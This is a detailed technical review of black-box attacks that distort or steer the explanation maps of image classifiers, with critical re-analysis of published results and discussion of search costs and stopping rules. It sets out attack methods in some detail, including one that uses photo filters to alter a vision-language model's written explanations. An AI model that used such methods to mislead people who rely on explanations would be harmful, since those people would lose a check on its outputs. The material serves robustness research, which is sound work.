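Integrated Gradients ranked first on both measures for every network. Its lead in the worst case hardly matters, because the genetic algorithm reduced every average correlation to 0.12 or less. The explainers differ much more in how often they fail by chance. On the DLA network, the figures correspond to a typical failure rate of about 1.3% for Grad-CAM and less than one in a trillion for Integrated Gradients.

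The ranking changed on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues tested 20 images with a larger network. The worst-case PCC was 0.19 for Integrated Gradients, 0.23 for Grad-CAM and 0.32 for FullGrad, which combines gradient maps from all the layers. Grad-CAM's stability also had a drawback, because the search could keep the Grad-CAM map almost intact when the label changed, with a PCC of 0.94, compared with 0.52 for Integrated Gradients.

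### LIME, SHAP and moving patches

According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in 2018 that perturbation-based explainers are especially prone to instability. Huang and colleagues' description of their tests of LIME and SHAP as the first robustness evaluation of such explainers is therefore too broad. Their search for a worst case on images without altering the model is newer.

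The tests used 50, 200 or 500 masked copies per explanation, on images divided into about 40 patches. In every setting, the same-label search brought the PCC below 0.002. The lowest average was 0.0000086, but a correlation of 0.001 would equally show that the maps are unrelated. The values got this small mostly because the objective keeps rewarding candidates for getting closer to zero.

On MNIST, the values of ln P correspond to typical failure rates between 63% and 73%, so most random inputs in the norm ball changed the explanation, and finding a failure hardly required a search. On CIFAR-10, the rates were between 1% and 3%.

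LIME normally recomputes the patches for each altered image, so noise can move the patch boundaries. In the most informative test, Huang and colleagues repeated the search for LIME with 200 masks but made LIME keep the original patches.

| Data set | Worst PCC, free patches | Worst PCC, fixed patches | ln P, free patches | ln P, fixed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00007 | 0.363 | −0.37 | −34 |
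| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | −3.78 | −100 |
| CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.355 | −4.06 | −100 |

Fixing the patches made chance failures extremely rare on all three data sets. It also raised the worst-case PCC considerably on MNIST and CelebA, though both values stayed below 0.4. On CIFAR-10, a search could still find failures.

In Huang and colleagues' table, changing one step of LIME while keeping the same model reduced the typical failure rate on MNIST from 69% to about one in 10¹⁵. For LIME, this contradicts their conclusion from the LIME and SHAP tests that poor robustness comes from the geometry of the model, not from the explainer.

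### How much is LIME's own noise?

LIME draws its masks at random, so its map can change even when the image doesn't. Huang and colleagues note that LIME is inconsistent when it has fewer masks than patches. All their settings used more than 40 masks, but that may not be enough. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 unaltered ImageNet images. They compared the lists of the 20 most important patches using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches on both lists by the number on either. With the default settings, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, which means that two lists shared about 11 of their 20 patches. In an image with 40 patches, two random lists would share 10 on average.

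Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. By default, LIME gives more weight to masks that hide little of the image, but most random masks hide about half. In an image with 20 patches, a mask that hides half gets a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit and shrinks the whole explanation towards zero. PCC adds to the problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the coefficients, so it can be comparing mostly noise. A version of LIME that mainly draws masks close to the full image was stable with 200 to 400 masks.

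The instability isn't limited to images. *S-LIME* (2021) reports different explanations from repeated runs on a single test case for a random forest.

Huang and colleagues do not report rerunning LIME on an unaltered image, which would be the natural control. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the average rank correlation between pairs of runs that use the same image, patches and settings but newly drawn masks.

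An average is too lenient a control for a worst-case search, because the search keeps the most extreme of up to 500,000 results. Suppose that reruns on an unaltered image gave normally distributed PCC values with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 500,000 reruns would be about 0.33, which is below the 0.363 that the search found on MNIST with fixed patches, so noise alone could account for the whole result.

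The probability estimates make this unlikely, at least on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Noise of that size would push the PCC below 0.4 in about three of every 100,000 runs, so subset simulation would give a ln P of about −10. With fixed patches, the estimate reached the method's limit of −100 on both data sets, so new masks can't have disturbed those maps much. This is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' results unless the program reused the same masks or used different weights.

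Even with a fixed random seed, LIME's masks could reintroduce noise when the patches are free to change. If an altered image has 41 patches instead of 40, LIME needs masks of a different length, and the same seed may produce an entirely different set. The results with free patches may therefore reflect both moved boundaries and new masks. On CelebA, going from 50 masks to 500 reduced LIME's typical failure rate from 31% to 0.4%, which suggests that masks matter. On MNIST, however, the rate rose slightly, and Huang and colleagues conclude that more masks don't help significantly.

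### Training networks for stable explanations

Huang and colleagues also compared ordinary training with Hessian regularisation and adversarial training. Hessian regularisation penalises large second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, so that the gradient changes slowly. Adversarial training uses inputs altered to cause misclassification. The table gives the results of the same-label search for all three methods.

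| Data set | Training | Test accuracy | Worst-case PCC | ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.991 | 0.06 | −4 |
| MNIST | Hessian | 0.989 | 0.17 | −21 |
| MNIST | adversarial | 0.989 | 0.21 | −29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.878 | 0.02 | −19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian | 0.779 | 0.08 | −99 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.703 | 0.25 | −100 |
| CelebA | ordinary | 0.917 | 0.08 | −22 |
| CelebA | Hessian | 0.904 | 0.09 | −100 |
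| CelebA | adversarial | 0.789 | 0.55 | −100 |

Adversarial training gave the best worst-case results on every data set. The average PCC rose above 0.4 only on CelebA, where the network lost almost 13 percentage points of accuracy.

The CelebA results with Hessian regularisation are the paper's best evidence for searching as well as sampling. The regularisation lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and made failures too rare for subset simulation to find, but the genetic algorithm still found maps with an average correlation of 0.09. A tester who used only random inputs would have concluded that the explanations were stable.

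The changed-label results for adversarially trained networks are harder to interpret. The highest margin J that the search found averaged −0.16 on MNIST, −0.67 on CIFAR-10 and −0.45 on CelebA. These averages are negative, so that search found no misclassified input for at least some images. The changed-label problem would have no known solution for those images, but the paper still reports an average PCC for each data set and doesn't explain how it treats such images.

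Huang and colleagues see a strong correlation between robust predictions and robust explanations, and they support it with a bound. Suppose that the gradient of the loss ℓ changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. Then, within a distance r of x,

|ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)| ≤ ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ r + K r² / 2,

and a gradient map changes by at most Kr. A small K therefore limits both changes. But these are upper limits, so they don't imply that the actual changes rise and fall together. ReLU networks generally have no finite K either, because their gradients jump at the kinks.

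Penalising the gradient itself was an exception. It halved the worst-case margin on CelebA, from 51 to 25, but the worst-case PCC fell slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06. This may be partly because PCC doesn't depend on scale, so shrinking a gradient map doesn't change its correlation with other maps.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, disputed the connection. They used a white-box attack on softplus networks that pushes the explanation map of one image towards that of another, and measured robustness by the squared distance that remained. On CIFAR-10, the strongest adversarial training they tried raised accuracy under attack from zero to 35% and the remaining distance from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), which agrees with SAFARI's findings. But the distance before the attack also rose, from 10.4 to 18.6.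 The attack removed 40% of the distance on the ordinary network and 38% on the adversarially trained one, so in relative terms it worked almost equally well on both.

Chen and colleagues then added a training term that makes the map less or more sensitive to random noise. On a small convolutional network, accuracy under attack stayed at about 35%, but the remaining distance was 1.3 with the less sensitive maps and 7.6 with the more sensitive ones. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness may not be strongly correlated.

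The result depends on how the paper measures robustness. For the network with the less sensitive maps, the distance to the target map was only 3.6 before the attack began, compared with 16.9 for the network trained without the extra term. A network whose maps barely respond to noise thus counts as less robust in this test, but it might well count as more robust in the same-label search, which looks for a large change from the original map. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can change the stability of explanations without changing the robustness of predictions, but weaker evidence against the finding that adversarial training stabilises explanations.

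Some of Chen and colleagues' figures also need checking. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, one adversarially trained network classified 74% of the attacked images correctly but only 63% of the unaltered ones.

No independent group appears to have rerun the genetic search itself. The survey *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method but doesn't test it. A useful replication would replace 1/PCC with 1 − PCC, rerun LIME on each unaltered image, and give a single-candidate random search the same number of queries as the genetic search.

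## Attacks that impose a chosen explanation (2022–2025)

SAFARI's same-label search accepts any explanation that differs enough from the original. In a more demanding attack, the attacker chooses a specific explanation in advance and makes the explainer return it, while keeping the image and the prediction almost the same. Dombrowski and colleagues did this with gradients, and from 2022 other groups tried to do it, or something close to it, using only queries.

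A small example shows why this goal is harder. Suppose the original map is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the attacker wants (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). A candidate with the map (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) is as far from the original map as the target is, so it would be a full success if the attacker wanted any large change. But it is no closer to the target than the original map is.

### AttaXAI

Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, built AttaXAI, an attack on systems that return class scores and an explanation map for every image. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, architecture or training data. AttaXAI alters an image to bring its explanation map closer to a target map, which is the explanation of a second, unrelated image. As in Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, the loss combines the squared distance to the target map with the squared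 change in the class scores. AttaXAI weights these terms by α and β.

The attack lowers the loss with a natural evolution strategy, as Ilyas and colleagues did against classifiers. In each round it queries the classifier and explainer on noisy copies of the current image and uses the results to estimate the slope of the loss. It moves the image a small step down that slope and adjusts the width of the noise in the same way. It then reduces the step size by 0.1% and repeats until the 50,000 queries run out. The printed algorithm adds the slope instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss, so the program presumably reverses the sign.

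AttaXAI has no parents or crossover, so it is not a genetic algorithm of the kind used in GenAttack and SAFARI. Because it follows a smoothed slope, it doesn't need a copy of a ReLU network with softplus in place of ReLU.

Tamam and colleagues also want the altered image to stay close to the original, but the loss has no term for this and the algorithm has no projection step. The image therefore drifts further away the longer the search runs.

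### How close the maps came

The tests covered four networks and five explainers: plain gradients, Gradient×Input, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation. Each combination used 100 random pairs of images. Every altered image kept its original label. The table gives the average squared error between the altered map and its target, and the average squared change to the image.

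| Network and data | Map error, 10,000 queries | Map error, 50,000 queries | Image change, 10,000 queries | Image change, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 | 0.033 |

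The paper prints the last entry as 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the value at 40,000 queries was 0.027, so the exponent must be a misprint.

Both the map errors and the numbers in the maps are tiny. If each map is rescaled to add up to one, as the size of the errors suggests, the average entry in a 224 × 224 map is 0.00002. An error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ then corresponds to a typical difference of 1.4 times the average entry. On CIFAR-100, the typical difference is about equal to the average entry. Tamam and colleagues also mention errors near 10⁻¹⁰ for VGG16 on ImageNet, with most settings and every explainer except Guided Backpropagation. Those errors would correspond to a typical difference of about half the average entry.

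These figures don't fit the claim that the altered and target maps in the example pictures are "essentially" identical. A stronger test would compare the final error with the error before the attack, but the results table omits the earlier error. Tamam and colleagues set no threshold for success and acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't always make an attack look more convincing.

The last 40,000 queries reduced the map error by only a quarter to a third, while the squared change to the image more than tripled. A typical change of 0.18 per value would be 46 brightness steps if pixels run from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. If the networks received standardised pixels, as is common, the same change would be about 10 steps.

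Most of this drift seems to have come from errors in the estimated slope, so much of it may be wasted. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, steps in a constant direction would multiply the squared change by 25, and purely random steps would multiply it by five. The actual factor was just over three, partly because the steps shrank over time, and it was almost the same for all four networks. A penalty on the image change, or a projection after each step, would limit the drift.

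The weights in the objective may also have limited the attack on CIFAR-100, where α was 10⁷ and β was 10⁶. If the reported errors are the ones in the objective, the term for the class scores was about 33 times as large as the term for the map after 10,000 queries on VGG16, so the search was mainly preserving the prediction. On ImageNet, where α was 10¹¹, the map term was larger.

Plain gradient maps were the easiest to steer on every network. Guided Backpropagation was the hardest on three of the four, and Tamam and colleagues call it the most robust method. But on Inception v3 it was as easy to steer as plain gradients. SAFARI also found Guided Backpropagation's maps among the easiest to distort. That finding and Tamam and colleagues' result can both be right, because a map can be easy to distort but hard to steer towards a particular target. The squared error also depends on how concentrated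 an explainer's maps are, so comparing explainers also requires the distances between the maps and their targets before the attack.

### The microbial genetic algorithm

An attacker may instead want a wrong prediction with an innocent-looking explanation. The chosen map is then the original image's own. Abdukhamidov, Juraev and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box and Target-specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, pursued this goal with a microbial genetic algorithm, which holds contests between two candidates at a time:

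```
run a gradient attack on a substitute network and its explainer
P ← the resulting changes, each value set to +ε or −ε by its sign
repeat:
    pick two members of P at random
    winner, loser ← order them by fitness on the target
    child ← for each feature, the winner's value with a set
            probability, otherwise the loser's
    flip the sign of a few features of child
    if the target misclassifies child: return it
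    replace loser with child
```

In effect, the loser copies some features from the winner and then mutates. The best candidate wins every contest it enters, so it survives without a separate elitism step.

AdvEdge, the gradient attack that supplies the starting population, has full access to the substitute network and is designed to cause a misclassification while keeping the substitute's explanation unchanged. It also concentrates the changes on edges in the image, where they are harder to see. The genetic algorithm seems to undo this concentration, because its starting rule adds ε even to values that AdvEdge did not change.

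Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet and DenseNet as substitutes. The attack fooled Inception v3 95% of the time and the other targets at least 99% of the time. The median number of queries was five in every test. That is probably the number needed to score the starting population, since the average was also exactly five when CAM was the explainer and the substitute was the target itself. For at least half of the photographs, then, applying the gradient attack's output to the target was enough, and crossover and mutation contributed little or nothing. When the substitute and target were different networks, a minority of difficult images raised the average to roughly 160 to 480 queries.

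The success rate counts only misclassifications. A separate measure, the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after the attack, shows the effect on the explanations. The results therefore don't show how often the attack fooled the classifier and the explainer at the same time. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) repeats two of the 2022 results and also reports the two measures separately.

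According to the 2023 version, the attacker also has no access to the target's explainer. The genetic search therefore can't select candidates that preserve the explanation, and it stops as soon as the label changes. Any similarity between the explanations must come from the starting population or from the explainer's own stability. One of the explainers was CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that also produces blurred maps. SAFARI could keep a Grad-CAM map almost intact when the label changed on ImageNet, so a high overlap may be fairly easy to achieve. Running an ordinary misclassification attack on the same photographs would show how much AdvEdge's extra term contributes.

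Related attacks use different feedback from the target. Abdukhamidov and Abuhamad (2023), in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, describe a version called QuScore that refines its candidates using feedback scores from the combined system. They report that it withstands several defences that preprocess the image. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* presents an attack that uses only the target's decisions and makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class.

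### Circles instead of pixels

AttaXAI's five explainers all produce fairly detailed maps. Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, argue that attacks on individual pixels need many queries and work poorly against coarser explainers such as Grad-CAM and LIME. One likely reason is that independent pixel noise mostly cancels when averaged. If an explainer responds mainly to the average colour of a 32 × 32-pixel patch, such noise in the patch's 1,024 pixels moves that average only about 1/32 as much as it moves a typical pixel.

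Williams and colleagues instead paint semi-transparent coloured circles over the image and optimise them with an evolution strategy. The pixels inside a circle all shift towards the same colour, so their changes add up across a patch. Large circles can affect a coarse explanation, and small circles can affect a detailed one.

Circles also shrink the search space. Seven numbers describe each circle: two for position, one for radius, three for colour and one for opacity. A hundred circles would need 700 numbers, whereas a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528. Mutating one of these numbers moves, resizes or recolours a whole circle, much as one gene in the CPPN pictures affected the whole image.

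Opacity limits how far a circle can change a pixel. At 5% opacity, one circle can change a pixel value by at most 5% of the brightness range, but ten overlapping circles can change it by up to 40%.

Williams and colleagues report that their attack outperformed the best earlier techniques on medical and natural images. This is plausible because, in the results for Square Attack, the shape of the changes mattered more than the number of candidates. For the same reason, the gain may come more from the circles than from the evolution strategy.

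### Explanations in words

Some models explain their outputs in sentences, and an attacker who sees only the inputs and outputs can't compute a gradient for those sentences. *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations*, by Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, attacks NLX-GPT, a model that names the activity in a photograph and gives a written reason. One version changes the predicted activity but keeps the reason similar, and the other keeps the predicted activity but changes the reason.

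Their search applies ordinary photo filters, such as contrast and saturation, but leaves skin untouched because odd skin colours would look suspicious. A genetic algorithm chooses the sequence of filters, and an evolution strategy inside it sets their strengths. The search aims for the best trade-off between the filters' effect on the explanation and the image's similarity to the original. With ten sequences over ten generations, and five settings over three generations for each sequence, it can test up to about 1,500 images.

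Baia and colleagues based their definition of success on human judgement. They scored the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 1. Two descriptions of a man on a bridge with a backpack scored 0.97, and replacing the second with a description of a man in a field with a frisbee lowered the score to 0.69. They used eleven people's ratings of pairs of explanations to set the dividing line at 0.85. AttaXAI would benefit from a similar test, in which viewers say whether an altered map looks more like its target or the original.

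### Borrowing from the runner-up class

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, use no search at all. If a classifier's top class for a photograph is "dog" and its second choice is "cat", their attack works as follows:

1. From a collection of images, choose the cat photograph that the classifier is most confident about.
2. Ask the explainer which colour values in that photograph count most in favour of "cat", and keep the top share k.
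3. Blend those values into the dog photograph at the same positions, with a weight α of 3% to 15%.

They tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a transformer. The table compares how much the attack and Gaussian noise changed the explanations, both at α = 6% and k = 20%. Each figure is the total absolute change in the map divided by the total size of the original map, so it can exceed 100%.

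| Explainer | ResNet-18, EXIAA | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, EXIAA | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size (saliency) | 68.9% | 58.3% | 84.7% | 49.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.5% | 63.0% | 76.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 66.9% | 58.1% | 129.3% | 68.7% |

Pesce and colleagues conclude that their attack significantly outperforms noise at equal α. That holds for the transformer, but noise outperformed the attack on ResNet-18 with two of the three explainers when k was 1%, the setting that changes the image least.

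At equal settings, the attack also had a larger side effect on ResNet-18 than the noise did. It changed the classifier's confidence by about 3.2 percentage points in the tests above, while the noise changed it by 1.3. Stronger noise, with α = 9% and k = 50%, changed the confidence by about 3.3 points and altered the explanations more than the attack did, by 72%, 86% and 80% for the three explainers. On ViT-B16, a comparison at similar changes in confidence gives mixed results. These findings make EXIAA's advantage on ResNet-18 doubtful, but they don't show that noise is the better attack, because the stronger noise may be easier to see.

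With 50 pictures of each class, an attacker using EXIAA would need 51 classifier queries, one for the original picture and one for each picture of the runner-up class, plus one explanation. AttaXAI's query budget is about 1,000 times as large.

In return, evolutionary search gives an attacker control over the result. With EXIAA, an attacker can change an explanation but can't choose the new one, and the method doesn't check how its blend has affected the label or the map. A search uses this feedback and can correct a candidate whose prediction has started to shift. An attacker who only wants to disrupt an explanation has little reason to use a search until simpler methods fail.

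No published experiment compares AttaXAI and EXIAA directly, and their results are measured differently. AttaXAI is judged by how close the explanation comes to a target map, and EXIAA by how far it moves from the original explanation. The two could be compared on AttaXAI's measure by blending the strongest features of its target image into the original image and measuring the explanation's distance to the target map. If blending achieved most of AttaXAI's result, the search would add little. If it fell short, the blended image could still serve as a starting point for the search, as AdvEdge's output does for the microbial algorithm.

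### Who gets to see the explanation

Tamam and colleagues say it is realistic for a system to return an explanation map with every query, and they cite reviews of explainable AI, mostly in medicine. Those reviews show that people use explanations, but not that an outsider could request 50,000 of them. For example, a radiologist may see a heat map that never leaves the hospital.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, distinguish five ways in which attackers obtain explanations. Their review concerns attacks that steal models or private data, but the same distinctions apply here:

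- The service returns an explanation for the attacker's own query. AttaXAI needs this, thousands of times over.
- The attacker derives an explanation from the model's predictions or from a substitute model. The microbial attack uses a substitute.
- Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation made for another person. One such report could supply a target map, but it can't guide a search.
- The attacker has privileged access, for example as a developer. Such a person can often use gradients and has less need of a black-box search.
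- The owner publishes a simplified model that explains the system as a whole. It doesn't return the maps that AttaXAI needs.

Hiding the explanations gives little protection if the explainer is LIME or SHAP, because an attacker can run either one using only the model's outputs. The obstacle is then the number of queries. At 200 masks per explanation, a search over 50,000 candidates would take ten million queries. The attacker's patches and masks might also differ from those of the real system.

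Gradient maps raise the opposite problem, because a system that returns them is hardly a black box. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Milli and others that recovered all the weights of a linear model with one gradient query. A copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when the service returned only labels. Larger networks are much harder to copy. Another attack needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

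AttaXAI uses each map only to compute a distance. If the network is small, an attacker who can collect thousands of gradient maps might do better to train a copy of the network and apply Dombrowski and colleagues' white-box attack to the copy. However, a copy that makes the same predictions may not produce the same explanations.

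## What a search costs and when to stop it

AttaXAI stopped after 50,000 queries and SAFARI's genetic algorithm after 500 generations, whether or not the results were still improving. How many evaluations a search can run depends mainly on how much time or compute each one takes.

### The price of a generation

A genetic algorithm that keeps N candidates for t generations costs roughly

t × N × (c_fitness + c_crossover + c_mutation),

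where each c is the cost for one candidate. Huang and colleagues give this formula and treat the fitness cost as the cost of computing the explanation and its discrepancy. They timed this for 1,000 inputs, a full generation in their search, on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Multiplying their timings by 500 generations gives the time to search around one image:

| Explainer | 1,000 explanations, CelebA | Full search, CelebA | Full search, CIFAR-10 | Full search, MNIST |
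|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.0620 s | 31 s | 45 s | 10 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0887 s | 44 s | 61 s | 17 s |
| DeepLift | 0.1029 s | 51 s | 65 s | 19 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.2759 s | 138 s | 166 s | 26 s |
| SHAP | 692.75 s | 96 hours | 36 hours | 3.6 hours |
| LIME | 739.59 s | 103 hours | 41 hours | 14 hours |

For 100 CelebA images, one after another, the search would take 52 minutes with Gradient×Input and 14 months with LIME.

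The timings agree fairly well with another run time in the paper. At the CIFAR-10 speed, 100 million Gradient×Input explanations should take 152 minutes, and Huang and colleagues report 154 minutes for the random sampling they used as a reference. For MNIST, the predicted time is 34 minutes and the reported time is 22.

The table leaves out crossover and mutation. This hardly matters for LIME, but it may for gradient maps. Each CelebA generation contains about 12 million pixel values, and crossover and mutation on a CPU could easily take longer than the 0.06 seconds needed for the explanations.

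Running the network probably takes only a small part of LIME's time. Gradient×Input needs a forward and a backward pass per image, so the A100 can run 1,000 CelebA images through the network in at most 0.062 seconds. Even with 1,000 masks per explanation, a generation's million masked images would take about one minute of the 12 minutes LIME took. The rest is presumably spent dividing images into patches, building the masked copies and fitting the regressions. A more efficient program might shorten the 103 hours considerably.

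An outside searcher pays for queries, and a faster program doesn't reduce the number needed. Explaining 500,000 candidates with 200 masks each takes 100 million queries, which would cost $240,000 at the $2.40 per thousand predictions that Ilyas and colleagues cited. At the same price, GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries on ImageNet would cost about $27.

### Six candidates or a thousand

GenAttack keeps six candidates and SAFARI keeps 1,000 because the two searches face different limits. Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that a large search space calls for a large population, but each extra candidate in GenAttack adds a query per generation. Huang and colleagues ran SAFARI's target model on their own hardware, where a graphics processor can evaluate many inputs at once.

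Suppose a search needs 130 generations with a population of six but only 40 with a population of 1,000. The larger population uses 40,000 evaluations instead of 780, so it costs about 50 times as much for someone who pays per query. But if the processor handles 1,000 inputs about as quickly as six, the larger population finishes in less than a third of the time.

This advantage probably disappears with LIME. A single LIME explanation already requires running the model on hundreds of masked images, so 1,000 explanations are likely to take far longer than six. A smaller population would then save time as well as queries.

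SAFARI's own tests suggest that fewer evaluations would have been enough. With 1,000 candidates, the correlation between the original and altered maps levelled off after about 300 generations. Increasing the population beyond 500 made little difference, and population size mattered even less in longer searches. A search with 500 candidates and 300 generations would use 150,000 evaluations instead of 500,000, and would cut the LIME search on CelebA from 103 hours to about 31. But these tests used Gradient×Input and only a few images. A search against LIME may level off later, because LIME's maps change in jumps.

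### A smaller image and smaller steps

One of GenAttack's two refinements for ImageNet was to search for a coarse noise pattern and enlarge it by bilinear resizing, which fills in new pixels by blending their neighbours. The paper gives the pattern's size as 96. If that means 96 × 96 pixels with three colour channels, the search had to choose 27,648 values instead of the 268,203 in Inception v3's input.

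The drawback is that the search can no longer produce fine patterns. Fawzi and colleagues' result for random subspaces gives a rough idea of the loss. With a tenth of the dimensions, the worst-case change must be about three times as long as in the full space. GenAttack still succeeded on all 100 images with the same L∞ limit of 0.05. Either the limit left enough room for longer changes, or smooth patterns are more effective than random ones of the same size.

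The other refinement reduces mutation when progress stalls. The probability of changing a value, ρ, and the largest change as a share of the limit, α, follow

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵖ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵖ),

where p goes up by one whenever the best fitness fails to improve for 100 generations. At first, mutation changes half of the values by up to 0.02 each. Once both settings reach their minimum, it changes a tenth of them by up to 0.0075. Large steps are useful early on but mostly overshoot later, which is also why Square Attack shrinks its squares.

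ρ reaches its minimum after 16 such stalls, which take at least 1,600 generations. The median search lasted about 1,850 generations, so many searches probably succeeded before ρ had fallen that far.

Together, the refinements cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081 on the ordinary network, and from 163,995 to 21,966 on the one with ensemble adversarial training. Alzantot and colleagues don't report the effect of the smaller noise image alone, so it is unclear how much each refinement contributed. They found that decaying mutation worked better than the fixed rates they tried.

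The printed algorithm scores the whole population in every generation, including the elite candidate it has just copied unchanged. If the target always gives the same output for the same input, storing the elite's score would also save one query in six.

### Targets with random output

Scoring the elite again is useful when the target's output is random. Against the defence that drops half of an image's pixels, Alzantot and colleagues averaged the outputs of 32 queries per candidate, which reduced the typical error by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. This also brought the median to 5,888 × 32 = 188,416 queries, and the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

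On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median was 804 queries with an L∞ limit a third as large. The defence raised the number of candidates about sevenfold, even with the looser L∞ limit, and averaging multiplied the number of queries by a further 32. The total number of queries exceeds the paper's limit of 100,000 for CIFAR-10, so that limit presumably applied to candidates in this test.

A searcher could use fewer queries by querying every candidate a few times and then querying only the best-scoring ones further, because a rough score is enough to rule out candidates that are clearly worse.

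Alzantot and colleagues counted a success only if the network gave the target label three times in a row. An input that gets this label half of the time has only a one in eight chance of passing. But a search can test its best candidate in every generation, and over 20 generations the same input would have a 93% chance of passing at least once. The success rate may therefore be lower than 70% if success means reliably fooling the defended network.

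### Why the best score is too good

Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true discrepancies that average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and measurement adds normal noise with the same standard deviation. The highest score will be about 0.73. Half of the variance comes from noise, so on average half of the top candidate's lead over the mean does too, and its true discrepancy is about 0.61.

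More generally, if the true values have a standard deviation s, the noise has a standard deviation σ, and each score is the average of m measurements, the share of the lead that is real is

s² / (s² + σ²/m).

In the example, averaging 32 measurements raises this share from 50% to 97%. But candidates become more alike as the search converges. If s falls to 0.005, less than a quarter of the lead is real, even with 32 measurements. A number of measurements that was enough at the start can therefore be too few near the end, when the search chooses its final answer.

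Measuring the elite again in each generation prevents one lucky score from keeping it at the top, but the final generation's leader may still be there because of a lucky score.

The remedy is to measure the finalists again with fresh randomness and report only the new results. This adds little time to the search. For LIME on CelebA, measuring 20 finalists 100 times each would take about 25 minutes, compared with 103 hours for the search. If the searcher uses these measurements to choose a single winner, the winner's score is again slightly too high, so the winner needs a new set of measurements.

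The number of repeats determines how strong a claim the searcher can make. Three successes in three new runs show with 95% confidence only that a finalist's success rate is above 37%, while 100 successes in 100 runs would show that it is above 97%. For LIME, each run needs new masks, and the unaltered image needs the same number of runs as a control.

### When progress stops

A search for the worst explanation has no natural end. The search can stop when successive generations bring no improvement, but Huang and colleagues used a fixed number of generations for simplicity.

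A plateau is weak evidence that the search has found the optimum. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of producing an improvement. The chance of 100 generations in a row without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so a rule that stops after 100 generations without an improvement would often end a search that could still improve. Waiting for 300 generations would lower the chance to 5%.

The population may also have converged too early. When all the candidates are near-copies of one another, crossover changes little, and only mutation can introduce new values. The search may then stay near a local optimum even if a much better candidate exists elsewhere in the norm ball. Recording the average distance between candidates helps show whether this has happened. If the candidates are still far apart, more generations may help. If they are nearly identical, the search needs a restart or more mutation.

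GenAttack reduces mutation whenever the search plateaus. This is sensible when large steps keep overshooting a nearby improvement, but it makes escaping the plateau less likely when the population has collapsed.

Restarting a search with different seeds also shows how much the result depends on chance. When Zarzecki and Arabas did this with a local search, the objective value varied for many images, so one run can be a poor guide to what a method can find. That search follows a single candidate, though, so it doesn't show how much a genetic algorithm's results would vary.

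SAFARI's budget of 500,000 evaluations is enough for three separate searches with 500 candidates and 300 generations each. If each search has a 40% chance of reaching the best region, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the three will reach it. Three similar results would be better evidence of having found that region than one long plateau, though all three searches could still miss a region that is small or hard to reach. Rudolph's convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee requires unlimited time.

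### A bound from one side

Let D* be the largest explanation discrepancy in the norm ball among inputs that keep their label. If any search method finds such an input with discrepancy D, then D* is at least D, which anyone can verify by running the model and explainer on that input. If the explainer is random, the claim has to be about its average output and be supported by fresh runs.

The search does not establish an upper limit on D*. If a tester considers any discrepancy above 0.5 dangerous and the search finds 0.7, the explanation has failed the test. If the search finds only 0.3, the explanation may be stable, or the search may have missed a worse input.

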